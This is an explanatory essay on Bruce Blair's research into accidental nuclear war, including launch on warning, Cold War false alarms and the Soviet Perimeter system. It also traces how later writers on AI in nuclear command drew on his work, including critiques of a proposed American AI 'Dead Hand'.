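# Bruce Blair's work in the debate over AI in nuclear command

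## What did Bruce Blair think could cause an accidental nuclear war?

Bruce Blair (1947–2020) was an American scholar of nuclear command who began his career as an Air Force officer. From 1972 to 1974 he was a launch control officer for the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos. He also served with the unit that maintained Looking Glass, an airborne command post that would have taken over if the commanders on the ground were dead. In the early 1980s he ran a highly classified study of nuclear command systems for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He then worked at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and later at Princeton, and he co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. For more than thirty years he argued that the United States and Russia were more likely to enter a nuclear war by mistake than by choice. Writers on artificial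 intelligence in nuclear command have since taken up his argument.

Blair studied what specialists now call NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), which comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. The practice that worried him most was launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before enemy warheads arrive. A Ploughshares working paper defines it as a policy under which radar or satellite data are enough to start a retaliation, without an explosion to confirm them. The National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified records, dates the practice in US strategy to the late 1970s and finds that successive administrations have kept it.

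### Weak command links and the pressure to launch early

Most American strategists of the Cold War judged the nuclear balance by counting weapons. They thought deterrence held if enough missiles and bombers could survive a Soviet first strike to wreck the Soviet Union afterwards. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair asked whether anyone would still be able to order the use of those surviving weapons. He concluded that the command system was too fragile for an effective retaliatory strike, and that this weakness gave Moscow a reason to attack first. According to a summary of the book in Peace Magazine's *Don't Count on NORAD's Computers*, the loss of as few as 50 targets would probably have disabled the American system. These included a handful of war rooms and satellite control stations, as well as commercial telephone exchanges, because the military leased many of its lines.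 The Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon* suggests that Blair's secret study for Congress reached a similar conclusion.

The rest of his argument follows from that weakness. Commanders who expect to lose the president, or contact with the president, cannot plan to absorb an attack and respond later. One alternative is for the president to give generals launch authority in advance, and every president from Eisenhower to Reagan signed instructions doing so. Another is to launch before the incoming warheads land. But a missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes about 15. In that time, the military has to detect and assess the attack, brief the leader, send the order and launch. The leader has only the remaining minutes to decide, and the only evidence of an attack at that point comes from sensors that sometimes fail.

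Even this might not be fast enough. In *Mad Fiction* (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair pointed out that Soviet submarines off the American coast could have destroyed Washington before anyone notified the president. He thought such doubts had pushed both sides towards the worse option of striking first in a crisis, while their own command systems still worked. Soviet leaders also feared losing their command posts, and their engineers built Perimeter, a backup system for passing on launch orders. Blair examined the Soviet side in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), for which he interviewed Russian officers who had served in missile and submarine launch crews.

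Blair's remedy was to allow more time before a nuclear response. In his 1985 book, he set a long-term goal of delaying any retaliatory strike by at least 24 hours. In written testimony to the U.S. Congress in 2019, he called for extending decision time, the minutes a leader has to choose a response, to days, weeks or months. To do this, he proposed investing in command links that could last as long as the submarines at sea, and scrapping the silo missiles.

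Franklin Miller, who had worked on deterrence policy in the Pentagon and the White House for most of three decades, disagreed with Blair when they appeared together at the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Outside Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Posture Update* (2019). Miller said that the president has the option of launching the silo missiles on warning, but that American deterrence does not rely on it. Blair agreed that the submarines can wait for months, but he disputed that launching the silo missiles on warning was merely an option. He liked to cite General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the planners had built procedures that pushed a president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack" (the Pentagon's usual term for launch on warning). If war plans depend on destroying targets with missiles that would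 not survive the first hour, and every exercise rehearses a prompt launch, a president who wants to wait has only a few minutes to overrule the plans and the procedures built around them. Miller described the policy correctly, but his statement does not settle what a president would actually do.

### From detection to launch

Blair described the launch sequence many times. The version below comes mainly from a long note to his 2019 testimony.

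| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the missiles | Satellites, then ground radars | Seconds after firing |
| Declare how confident they are that North America is under attack | Warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska | Within 3 minutes |
| Brief the president on the attack, the options and their consequences | Head of Strategic Command or a duty officer | Possibly under 1 minute |
| Decide whether and how to respond | President, with any advisers who have joined the call | 5 to 12 minutes |
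| Confirm the president's identity by code | President and Pentagon war room | A few seconds |
| Prepare and send the launch order | Pentagon war room | About 2 minutes |
| Fire up to 50 missiles in a squadron | Minuteman crews underground | Within 3 minutes |
| Begin firing submarine missiles | Submarine crews | A further 12 minutes |

The steps up to the firing of the silo missiles take about 20 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile in flight. Blair's estimates of how long the president would have to decide varied. In 2004 he put it at between zero and 12 minutes. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) he wrote that it could be six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. Much of the variation comes from flight time. If a submarine missile arrives in 15 minutes, and assessment takes three minutes, the briefing one, and sending and carrying out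 the order five, the president has six minutes left. With a 12-minute flight, the figure Blair used in 2004, the president has three.

This arrangement formally has humans in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until several people each take a positive step. Blair doubted that these steps involved much judgement. He told the House Armed Services Committee that an apparent attack sets off "the rote enactment of a prepared script", with no deliberation. In exercises, commanders press whoever is playing the president to approve a strike quickly, a practice officers called "jamming". Blair also reported that in drills, and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, key advisers often failed to join the conference call in time. Sometimes none did, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

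Blair told Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, that his years as a launch officer had shown him "the speed at which this process unfolds" and that there was "really no latitude to question an order".

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Blair's argument depends on false warnings (reports of attacks that are not happening), which occurred during the Cold War. In *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh counted six false warnings between 1978 and 1980 at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings.

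On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded an exercise tape that simulated one, and its contents had reached the live warning displays. Duty officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

Engineers later traced the alarm of 3 June 1980 to a different cause, a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar. The chip was in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts, and it had been putting stray digits where there should have been zeros. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The officers on duty grew suspicious because the numbers kept changing without any pattern and different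 command posts were seeing different things, while the sensors again showed nothing.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Blair in 2009 about a false alarm he had dealt with one night. He got a phone call reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was getting ready to call Carter, and wondering how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real, when a final call cancelled the alarm. Blair dates the episode to 1979 but blames a defective chip, which caused the false alarm of June 1980, so one of those details must be wrong.

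The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow. A new satellite system signalled, at its highest level of confidence, the launch of an American missile and then of four more. Petrov reported the warning as false. He later explained that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov avoided what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence suggests that it is wrong.

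The system worked in the sense that people caught every one of these errors, and Blair acknowledged in testimony to the U.S. Congress that no American false alarm of the Cold War reached a president in real time. But he said this had changed. More countries were testing more missiles, often without notice, and some newer weapons could manoeuvre in flight, which made their targets hard to predict. He said that in the decade or so before 2019, ambiguous launches had led several times to a call to the president and the first steps of the launch procedure. This claim rests largely on Blair's word. He gave no dates for the calls and did not say how close any of them came to a decision.

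### How much should one warning change a leader's mind?

The officers of 1979 and 1980 and Petrov had reasons for doubt that came from outside the alarm itself. Blair thought that such doubt was rational, and he used a piece of probability theory to show why. Bayes' rule gives the chance that something is true after a new piece of evidence, starting from the chance one gave it before. For an attack warning it reads:

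P(attack | warning) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack as judged before the warning arrives, d is the chance that the sensors would detect a real attack, and f is the chance that they would raise an alarm when there is no attack. Other analysts have described the American warning system in the same terms. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* starts from the fact that sensors can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening.

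In "The Logic of Intelligence Failure", published in Physics and Society's *FPS April 2004 Newsletter*, Blair used terrorism to show how repeated warnings should change an analyst's estimate of the risk of attack. Suppose an analyst gives an attack with hijacked planes a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the intelligence agencies miss a quarter of real attacks and raise a false alarm in a quarter of cases where there is no attack. Each alarm then multiplies the odds by three. After four alarms in a row, the analyst should still put the chance below 10%, and it takes seven to pass 50%. Blair meant this partly as a defence of the intelligence agencies after the attacks of September 2001, and partly as an argument against pre-emptive war, which requires certainty before there is enough evidence to justify it.

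He also discussed nuclear warning in that article but gave no figures for it, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack is again 1 in 1,000, and the sensors are far better than his spies, with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 such situations, the sensors would catch 99 of the 100 real attacks and give 999 false alarms in the 99,900 situations without an attack. Only 99 of the 1,098 warnings would be real, so a single warning would raise the chance of an attack to about 9%, and a leader who launched on it would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

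A second warning from an independent sensor raises the chance of a real attack to about 91%. But if the same fault produced both warnings, the chance stays near 9%. This problem arose in November 1979, when three command posts saw the same apparent attack. A hurried observer might have counted three confirmations, but every screen was showing data from one tape.

A leader's expectations before a warning matter as much as the sensors do. If the two countries are in a crisis and a leader already thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of an attack, one warning from the same equipment raises that estimate to about 92%. Blair found a version of this problem in NORAD's procedures, which in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions. A positive reading from any two of them justified a high-confidence report of an attack. In a tense week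 the intelligence reading would already be positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough to justify such a report.

In 2004 Russia's warning network was decaying, which made false alarms more likely. Blair still thought the danger of a launch on a false alarm had "declined dramatically", because neither the Russian nor the American president would believe that the other had attacked. That reasoning depended on friendly relations between the two countries, which did not last. By 2019 he was calling the risk of blundering into nuclear war the greatest immediate threat to the United States.

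The calculation has limits, some of which Blair pointed out. Nobody knows the true value of p, and leaders will start with different estimates of it. Real evidence is also less clear than a sensor's yes or no, and people tend to read an ambiguous report as support for what they already believe. A leader who stubbornly disbelieves the warnings could dismiss a real attack, though Blair expected a steady stream of reports from several reliable sensors to overcome that. The rule does show that independent evidence is very valuable, but such evidence takes time to arrive, so a president with six minutes may have to decide when the estimated probability is 9%.

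### Tight coupling, and what Blair knew from the inside

Other scholars of Blair's generation also thought that nuclear forces were prone to accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters now and then however careful their operators are. He looked for interactive complexity, where parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where one step triggers the next with little time or room to intervene. The best-known application of the idea to nuclear weapons is *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents in the American arsenal by the political scientist Scott Sagan.

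In the same issue of Physics and Society as Blair's article, Sagan wrote that the Indian and Pakistani arsenals were small and not complex, but were tightly coupled because the two countries are neighbours and a missile needs so little time to cross the border. Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, intelligence officers told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site, but no attack came.

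Blair adds to Perrow and Sagan an explanation of where tight coupling comes from. In a chemical plant much of it comes from the chemistry, but planners built it into the American launch system because they wanted the missiles out of their silos before Soviet warheads arrived and did not trust the command links to survive. Governments could therefore loosen it by changing weapons and procedures, which Blair called de-alerting. He also thought that peacetime safety records were a poor guide to safety in a crisis. In *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, Blair and Steinbruner (1991) observed that the safety standards engineers had developed for improbable disasters such as reactor meltdowns covered nuclear forces only in peacetime, not in an advanced crisis, when human judgement and ready weapons interact most dangerously.

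Correcting a detail in Schlosser's book, Blair explained that a single two-person Minuteman crew can "vote" to launch all fifty missiles in its squadron. A timer then runs for at least half an hour, and the missiles launch unless another surviving crew vetoes the vote. Outsiders don't usually know such details, which is partly why the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* lists his 1985 book among the field's early works.

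Blair's accounts are hard to check. His most famous disclosure was that until 1977 the code that unlocked the Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) wrote a rebuttal, standing by what he remembered from the launch centre.

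## Which writers on AI cite Blair, and for what?

At least two 2019 studies of AI and nuclear weapons cite Blair directly. One is a chapter by the disarmament researcher John Borrie in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), an essay collection from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Borrie relies on Blair's account of how launch crews behave. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), cites Blair more often, mostly for facts about equipment, but its argument depends on him less.

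| Citing work | Work by Blair | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Borrie, in Boulanin | *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), p. 181 | American and Russian duty officers may still go through the motions when a warning looks wrong |
| Borrie, in Boulanin | The same page | Airmen who follow preset launch instructions are part of an automated system |
| Horowitz and colleagues | The 1993 book as a whole | States can escalate a conflict without meaning to |
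| Horowitz and colleagues | The 1993 book, p. 129 | Moscow had an automated network for sending out battle orders |
| Horowitz and colleagues | *New York Times* article, October 1993 | Soviet commanders would have switched on Perimeter in a crisis |
| Horowitz and colleagues | *Washington Post* article, October 1996 | Automation let both countries re-aim their missiles very quickly |

### Launch crews as part of an automated system

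Borrie looked to the Cold War for lessons about AI because governments disclose very little about their current command systems. He pictured nuclear command as a dumb-bell. One weight stands for detection and early warning, the other for everything that follows a decision to launch, and machines already do much of the work in both. The bar between them stands for assessment and decision, which people still do themselves, as far as outsiders know. AI could shorten the bar by interpreting the warning and suggesting a response. Borrie wrote that the weights "should not touch", as they would if AI took over those tasks altogether and a warning led straight to a response.

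Borrie based that advice on Perrow, Sagan and Paul Bracken, another scholar of nuclear command. All three had warned that hidden interactions between the parts of a command system could end in catastrophe. Borrie uses Blair for the next step of the argument, that a government's promise to keep a person in the loop means little if that person only does what a machine would have done. His example comes from Blair's description of the American missile force, in which airmen sit in a bunker and launch if certain conditions hold. On this view, the airmen are themselves part of an automated system.

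Borrie called a system automated if fixed rules govern it and permit no deviation. By that definition, a system can be automated whether a circuit or a lieutenant carries out the rules. A crew that receives a valid order has to turn its keys, and Blair remembered having no latitude to question one. The crew therefore can't correct a mistake made earlier in the chain.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who reviews a warning. Suppose a system raises ten false alarms over several decades, and an officer who can compare each one with other evidence rejects nine and lets one through. If haste, drill or trust in the equipment leads the officer to reject only one, nine get through, even though a human is still formally in the loop. Borrie concluded that an AI system that prevents or discourages its operator from reassessing the situation could be as bad as one that treats people as cogs. The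 word "cog" comes from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which Borrie quotes on Soviet duty officers.

The inference from Blair's launch crews to AI is weaker than Borrie suggests. Crews are at the far end of the chain of command, and their superiors want them to obey. A crew that decided for itself whether the president was right would be taking over the president's decision. Crews can still guard against an order without valid codes, or one officer trying to launch alone. AI is more likely to be used for decision support, meaning software that assesses a situation or proposes options but does not give the order. It would mainly affect people in the middle of the chain whose job is to judge, as Petrov's was. Those people would become cogs only if the software, or the procedures around it, took away the time, information or confidence they need to disagree. Whether that happens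 depends on the design and can't be determined from a page about missile crews.

Blair thought something similar had already happened to the president. His testimony about a "prepared script", from the same year as Borrie's chapter, would have supported Borrie's inference better than the page Borrie cited, because it concerns the person who makes the decision.

Borrie's historical evidence is mixed too. He took the false alarm of June 1980 to show that American officers would follow procedure even when it should have been clear that something was wrong. Bomber crews did follow the script and start their engines, but other officers used their judgement, doubted the warning and called off the alert. The episode supports Borrie's advice to keep the two weights apart better than it supports the claim that duty officers are cogs.

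Borrie's source is also old. He wrote in 2019 about the "existing" American launch system and cited a book from 1993. Blair was still making the same point in 2018 and 2019, so he evidently didn't think it was out of date. But Borrie offers no newer evidence about the crews and procedures the book describes.

### What Horowitz and colleagues took from Blair

Horowitz and colleagues cover more ground than Borrie, including nuclear-armed drones, submarine hunting and the speed of conventional war. In their section on nuclear command, they say Blair described automation on both sides of the Cold War. Their example is the Soviet network for broadcasting orders, which they compare with an American system that came online in 1968. A person had to start the American system, but it could then keep transmitting the launch message even if an attack destroyed the command centres.

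Horowitz and colleagues also cite Blair on the aiming of missiles. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped keeping their missiles aimed at each other in peacetime, and the American ones reportedly pointed at the open ocean. With automation, either country could reportedly restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds. Russian missiles were also said to return to those targets by themselves if launched without a flight plan. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that an accidental launch of such a missile could start a nuclear war. They add that the ability to re-aim quickly probably made leaders more comfortable with ending peacetime targeting.

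These claims are about what machines could do. When Horowitz and colleagues turn to people, they take their evidence from authors other than Blair. They warn that keeping a human in the loop is not a "panacea", and their example is the American Patriot air-defence crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 although they had the final say on firing. Borrie, also writing in 2019, gives much the same warning but draws on Blair for it. Horowitz and colleagues cite Perrow on tight coupling and Sagan on the dilemma that nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on a valid order and must never launch without one.

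The part of the paper closest to Blair's main argument does not cite him. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to accept riskier automation if it doubts its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate. Such a state might automate its early warning to respond faster, or automate part of the launch procedure. Blair explained launch on warning in much the same way in his 1993 book, as a response to vulnerable command systems. In both accounts, a government takes more risks now because it fears it won't be able to retaliate later. But Horowitz and colleagues could have reached this idea through deterrence theory, which has dealt with vulnerable arsenals since the 1950s.

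Neither study cites Blair for an opinion about AI. The works they cite appeared between 1993 and 1996 and describe crews under orders and the automation of that period. Borrie and Horowitz et al. made the connection to AI themselves, so their citations don't support presenting Blair as a critic of AI.

### Second-hand routes

Some of Blair's work may have reached AI writers through other authors, but this is hard to show. The obvious place to look is writing on Perimeter, the Soviet system that Blair described in the *New York Times* in October 1993 under the headline "Russia's Doomsday Machine". Later writers often cite two accounts from 2009 instead, Hoffman's book and an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired*. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a threat to use nuclear weapons may be more believable if a machine would carry it out, and they cite Thompson for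 how the Soviet system worked. A 2019 paper by Horowitz and his colleagues had listed Blair's article next to Thompson's.

Blair wrote about Perimeter sixteen years before Hoffman and Thompson, but they did not necessarily draw on his work. Horowitz and colleagues also cite interviews with retired Soviet officers and officials, who spoke about the system between 1990 and September 1993, before Blair's article came out. A paper on AI can therefore include a fact about Perimeter that did not come from Blair, even indirectly.

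The false alarm that Zbigniew Brzezinski described to Blair raises the same difficulty. Borrie also tells the story and dates the alarm to 3 June 1980, but his source is a 2014 report by Chatham House, a London think tank.

Boulanin's own chapter in the SIPRI volume has a clear but slight second-hand link to Blair. He observes that nuclear command already relies heavily on automation, and he refers readers to Borrie's chapter, among others, for the Cold War history. Anyone who turns to Borrie's chapter will come across Blair.

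Blair's remedies appear in the same volume without his name. The executive summary describes the dangers of AI in nuclear forces as mostly old ones made worse, and lists existing solutions, including lowering the alert status of nuclear arsenals (de-alerting), which Blair had promoted for decades. Another chapter, on cyberattacks against nuclear command, recommends procedures that give leaders more time to decide. Many other people had argued for both measures by 2019, so neither recommendation is evidence that the volume drew on Blair's work.

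### Similar arguments without Blair

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held three workshops at which specialists in AI and in nuclear security discussed how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports the results. It covers many of the same subjects as Blair, but its reference list includes none of his work. It cites Hoffman for both Perimeter and the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

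Geist and Lohn describe a contradiction familiar from Blair's work. To deter a surprise attack, a government wants its retaliation to be certain, which encourages it to plan to launch while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. But this plan makes a false warning more dangerous, especially in a crisis. Their current example is Russia, whose leaders once expected mobile missiles to survive an American attack but now fear that better sensors and AI could find the launchers. Geist and Lohn think this fear helps to explain why Russia is investing again in large silo missiles, which it might have to launch during an attack or lose.

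Blair worried most about vulnerable command links, whereas Geist and Lohn worry more about the missiles themselves. Stronger command links would have met Blair's concern, but they would not protect a mobile launcher that an enemy can track. To protect these launchers, Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep certain weapons away from the areas where they operate.

They come closer to Borrie's use of Blair when they discuss AI as an adviser. They argue that an AI system could influence a launch decision without being connected to the weapons, because commanders who have watched it win war games may trust it as much as their human advisers, or more. Some workshop participants could not imagine a leader listening to a computer about nuclear war. Others easily could, and younger people seemed more comfortable with the idea. Borrie also cites this study, for the ways in which AI might threaten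 a country's ability to retaliate.

The physicist Tegmark (2015) made an earlier version of the argument in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*. He expected armed forces to find computers almost irresistible once the machines followed protocol more reliably than people. He thought this would be dangerous because Petrov had prevented a possible disaster by departing from protocol, and a computer in his place would have passed on the warning. He added that officers can ask a colleague how he reached a conclusion but may not be able to ask an opaque computer system. He also thought a leader who had delegated the decision in advance would feel less inhibited than one who had to order a launch in person.

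Tegmark does not cite Blair. His source for the history of near-accidents is a book by Eric Schlosser that Blair reviewed in 2014. But Blair's account of launch crews complicates Tegmark's argument. If the crews already follow protocol with almost no deviation, replacing them with a computer would remove less human judgement than Tegmark feared. The loss depends on how much freedom the person in the post had, so replacing Petrov would remove a great deal.

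Worries of this kind are now widespread. In February 2025, Lin (2025) used a chatbot to search for writing since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons and got several hundred results. Lin set aside work by or about the American military and work on arms control and verification, and found that most of the rest took a negative view, largely because of fears about accidental or inadvertent escalation. A chatbot search is a rough measure, but it suggests that fear of accidental war is too common among writers on AI to be good evidence that one of them has read Blair.

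Several recent pieces make points close to Blair's. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* warns that people may keep the final authority to launch while machines assess the enemy's intentions and narrow down the responses. Blair made a similar complaint about the officers who brief the president. In a book that the Arms Control Association reviewed, James Johnson treats delegation to machines as a continuum between fully human and fully automatic decisions. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, uses the Petrov case to argue that governments should protect the time between an alert and a response. The article attributes this lesson to four decades of arms control scholarship, which would include the work of Blair and many others.

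The most important use of Blair for current policy may be one that few people have made. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch, and cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi as evidence. If Blair was right about the crews, executing a launch already involves hardly any judgement, so keeping AI out of that step would leave the crews with almost nothing to decide. People would have to exercise their judgement earlier, when officers assess the warning and the president chooses a response.

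## What does the Soviet Dead Hand show about automated retaliation?

In 1993, Blair wrote in the *New York Times* that a missile the Soviet Union fired on 13 November 1984 had carried a radio transmitter and sent a second missile the order to launch. The first missile was fired from Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. About forty minutes later, as Smith (2009) recounts in *The Dead Hand*, a much larger SS-18 left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded both launches, but they attracted little attention at the time.

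Blair (1993) described the Dead Hand in an article published on 8 October 1993 under the headline "Russia's Doomsday Machine" (Princeton's copy is titled *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*). According to Blair, the Soviet general staff could prepare a radio station near Moscow for war by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If electronic devices at the station then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, the equipment would put together a launch order. A buried antenna would send the order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. Those rockets would fire themselves and broadcast the order for half an hour while flying over the missile fields, and the missiles below would launch without help from their crews. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic.

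Blair attributed all this to Russians who had designed and operated the system, and said that American officials had confirmed the main details. *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* (Cornwell, 1993) reported that several other specialists consulted by the *New York Times* agreed the theory was unlikely but by no means impossible. The Pentagon had no comment. Blair's reputation helped him. Slate later quoted Stephen Meyer, an MIT specialist on the Russian military, who thought Blair held himself to a higher standard of evidence than many intelligence officials did. Retired Soviet officers have since confirmed that the system, Perimeter, existed. They and later writers disagree with Blair's first account mainly over how much of the system was automatic.

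### Who launches the command rockets?

Later accounts agree on most of the sequence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe the sensors and the check on communications, and Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes the last step. Put together with Blair's article, they give this order of events:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
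3. If they find one, the system checks whether it still has a link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers fire the command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The dispute is about the officers in the bunker.

| Account | What happens once the link is dead |
|---|---|
| Blair, 1993 | The equipment forms and sends the order, with a small team present |
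| Blair, 2003, as quoted by Slate | Retaliation is "semi-automatic", and a person takes the final step |
| Geist and Lohn, 2018 | Authority passes to field commanders, always with a human in the loop |
| Borrie, 2019 | Dead Hand and Perimeter are separate things, and Dead Hand is the more automatic |
| Field, 2019 | Three officers launch the command rockets |

Geist and Lohn think that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed Dead Hand, and apparently rejected it in favour of Perimeter. If so, Blair's 1993 article treated the two as one system, though by 2003 his account was closer to theirs. The accounts differ less than the labels suggest, because Blair's included people in the bunker from the start. The important question is whether those people were free to refuse. The 1984 test can't settle this, because it showed only that a rocket could fire a distant missile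 by radio after the order had gone out.

If Perimeter's equipment makes the decision to launch, the system is a precedent for handing a nuclear launch to a machine. Cornwell concluded from Blair's article that no one in Russia could reverse a sensor's mistake. The lack of any accidental launch, which a supporter of automation might cite, is weak evidence that the system is safe unless leaders have switched it on during a crisis.

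If the officers make the decision, Perimeter is a precedent against full automation. The Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them all, about as strong a motive for automation as a government could have, and they still left the last step to people. But officers cut off in a bunker would know only that the sensors had reported explosions and that Moscow wasn't answering, whereas Petrov, in 1983, could compare his satellite alarm with ground radars. The officers might be as much a part of the automated system as Blair's Minuteman crews, so their presence alone would not make Perimeter a model of human control.

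Soviet planners turned down the "Dead Hand" design, so it shows only that they considered automating nuclear retaliation. Borrie's distinction helps correct the common claim in writing about AI that "Dead Hand" proves a superpower has already automated nuclear war.

Perimeter is also a poor guide to modern AI because it follows fixed rules, so an engineer can list the conditions for a launch and check each one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that people may not understand how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions. Geist and Lohn say Russian media have reported that Perimeter still exists and now uses some kind of AI, but they do not explain what the AI does.

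### Yarynich's defence of the system

Valery Yarynich, a colonel who spent thirty years in the Soviet rocket forces and general staff, helped build Perimeter. He answered Blair in the *New York Times* on 1 February 1994 with an article called "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". At least one reference list misdates it to 1 February 1993, eight months before the article it answers.

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. In 2009 he told Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, that the system was "very, very nice" because it removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military. He reasoned that a leader who receives a doubtful warning and expects to be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch on warning. With Perimeter, the leader can switch the system on and wait, because the Soviet Union will still retaliate if the warning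 is real. If the warning is false, there are no explosions, so nothing launches.

Invented numbers illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose that without Perimeter, a leader who waits loses any chance to retaliate, and would launch once a real attack seemed as likely as a false warning. If Perimeter gives a 90% chance of retaliation even if the leader dies, launching early gains only a tenth as much, while a launch by mistake is just as terrible. The same leader should then hold back until the odds of a real attack reach ten to one, a probability of about 91%.

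This is a good argument, and it shares Blair's premise that fragile command links push leaders to launch early. It is less clear that Soviet or Russian leaders behaved accordingly. Blair wrote in the same 1993 article that, nine years after the test, Russia still kept thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch. Perimeter may have given leaders a reason to wait, but they had kept the ability to launch at once.

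Perimeter is also dangerous because leaders would switch it on in a crisis, when mistakes are most likely. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis. Geist and Lohn call the threat of a huge automatic response "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides are moving nuclear forces to send signals.

Perimeter guards against error mainly by requiring both an explosion and a broken link to the leadership. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing by mistake during a crisis, and the two were independent, both would appear only once in 10,000 crises. But one event could cause both. Slate raised the possibility of terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb in Russia. If this happened in Moscow, the sensors would correctly detect an explosion and the leadership might well fall silent, though the United States had done nothing. The officers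 in the bunker would then need to work out who was responsible, and Perimeter's sensors could not identify the attacker.

Yarynich's argument doesn't depend on the United States knowing about Perimeter, because only the Soviet leaders had to know about the system in order to wait. It therefore holds despite another familiar objection, from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose title character points out that a doomsday machine is useless if you keep it secret. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have deterred an American government that hadn't heard of it.

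### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in August 2019, the American nuclear deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the United States might need a similar system. They start from Blair's concern about how little time a president would have to decide, and argue that newer weapons leave even less than Cold War missiles did. They quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive with even less notice if radar fails to detect them. A president might have six minutes at most to decide, a figure Blair also used.

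Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives before turning to AI. The United States could build forces and command links able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles moved by road and rail. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they face the same short warning and agree to negotiate. The first option is close to what Blair wanted. Lowther and McGiffin object that it means accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

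Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response and direct the forces. The president would still decide, but in advance, by approving a response to each kind of attack. They admit that AI often fails. They also note that nobody can practise nuclear war over and over, the way a program learns the board game Go. They write that their main concern is that decision time is shrinking, whichever remedy the country picks.

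Blair wanted to reduce the pressure to decide quickly by making it safe to wait, whereas Lowther and McGiffin would have the president decide before the crisis. A president who plans ahead has time to think about policy and take advice that would be impossible to get in six minutes, but can't judge in advance whether a particular warning is true. The machine would have to make that judgement, which was the one that mattered in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

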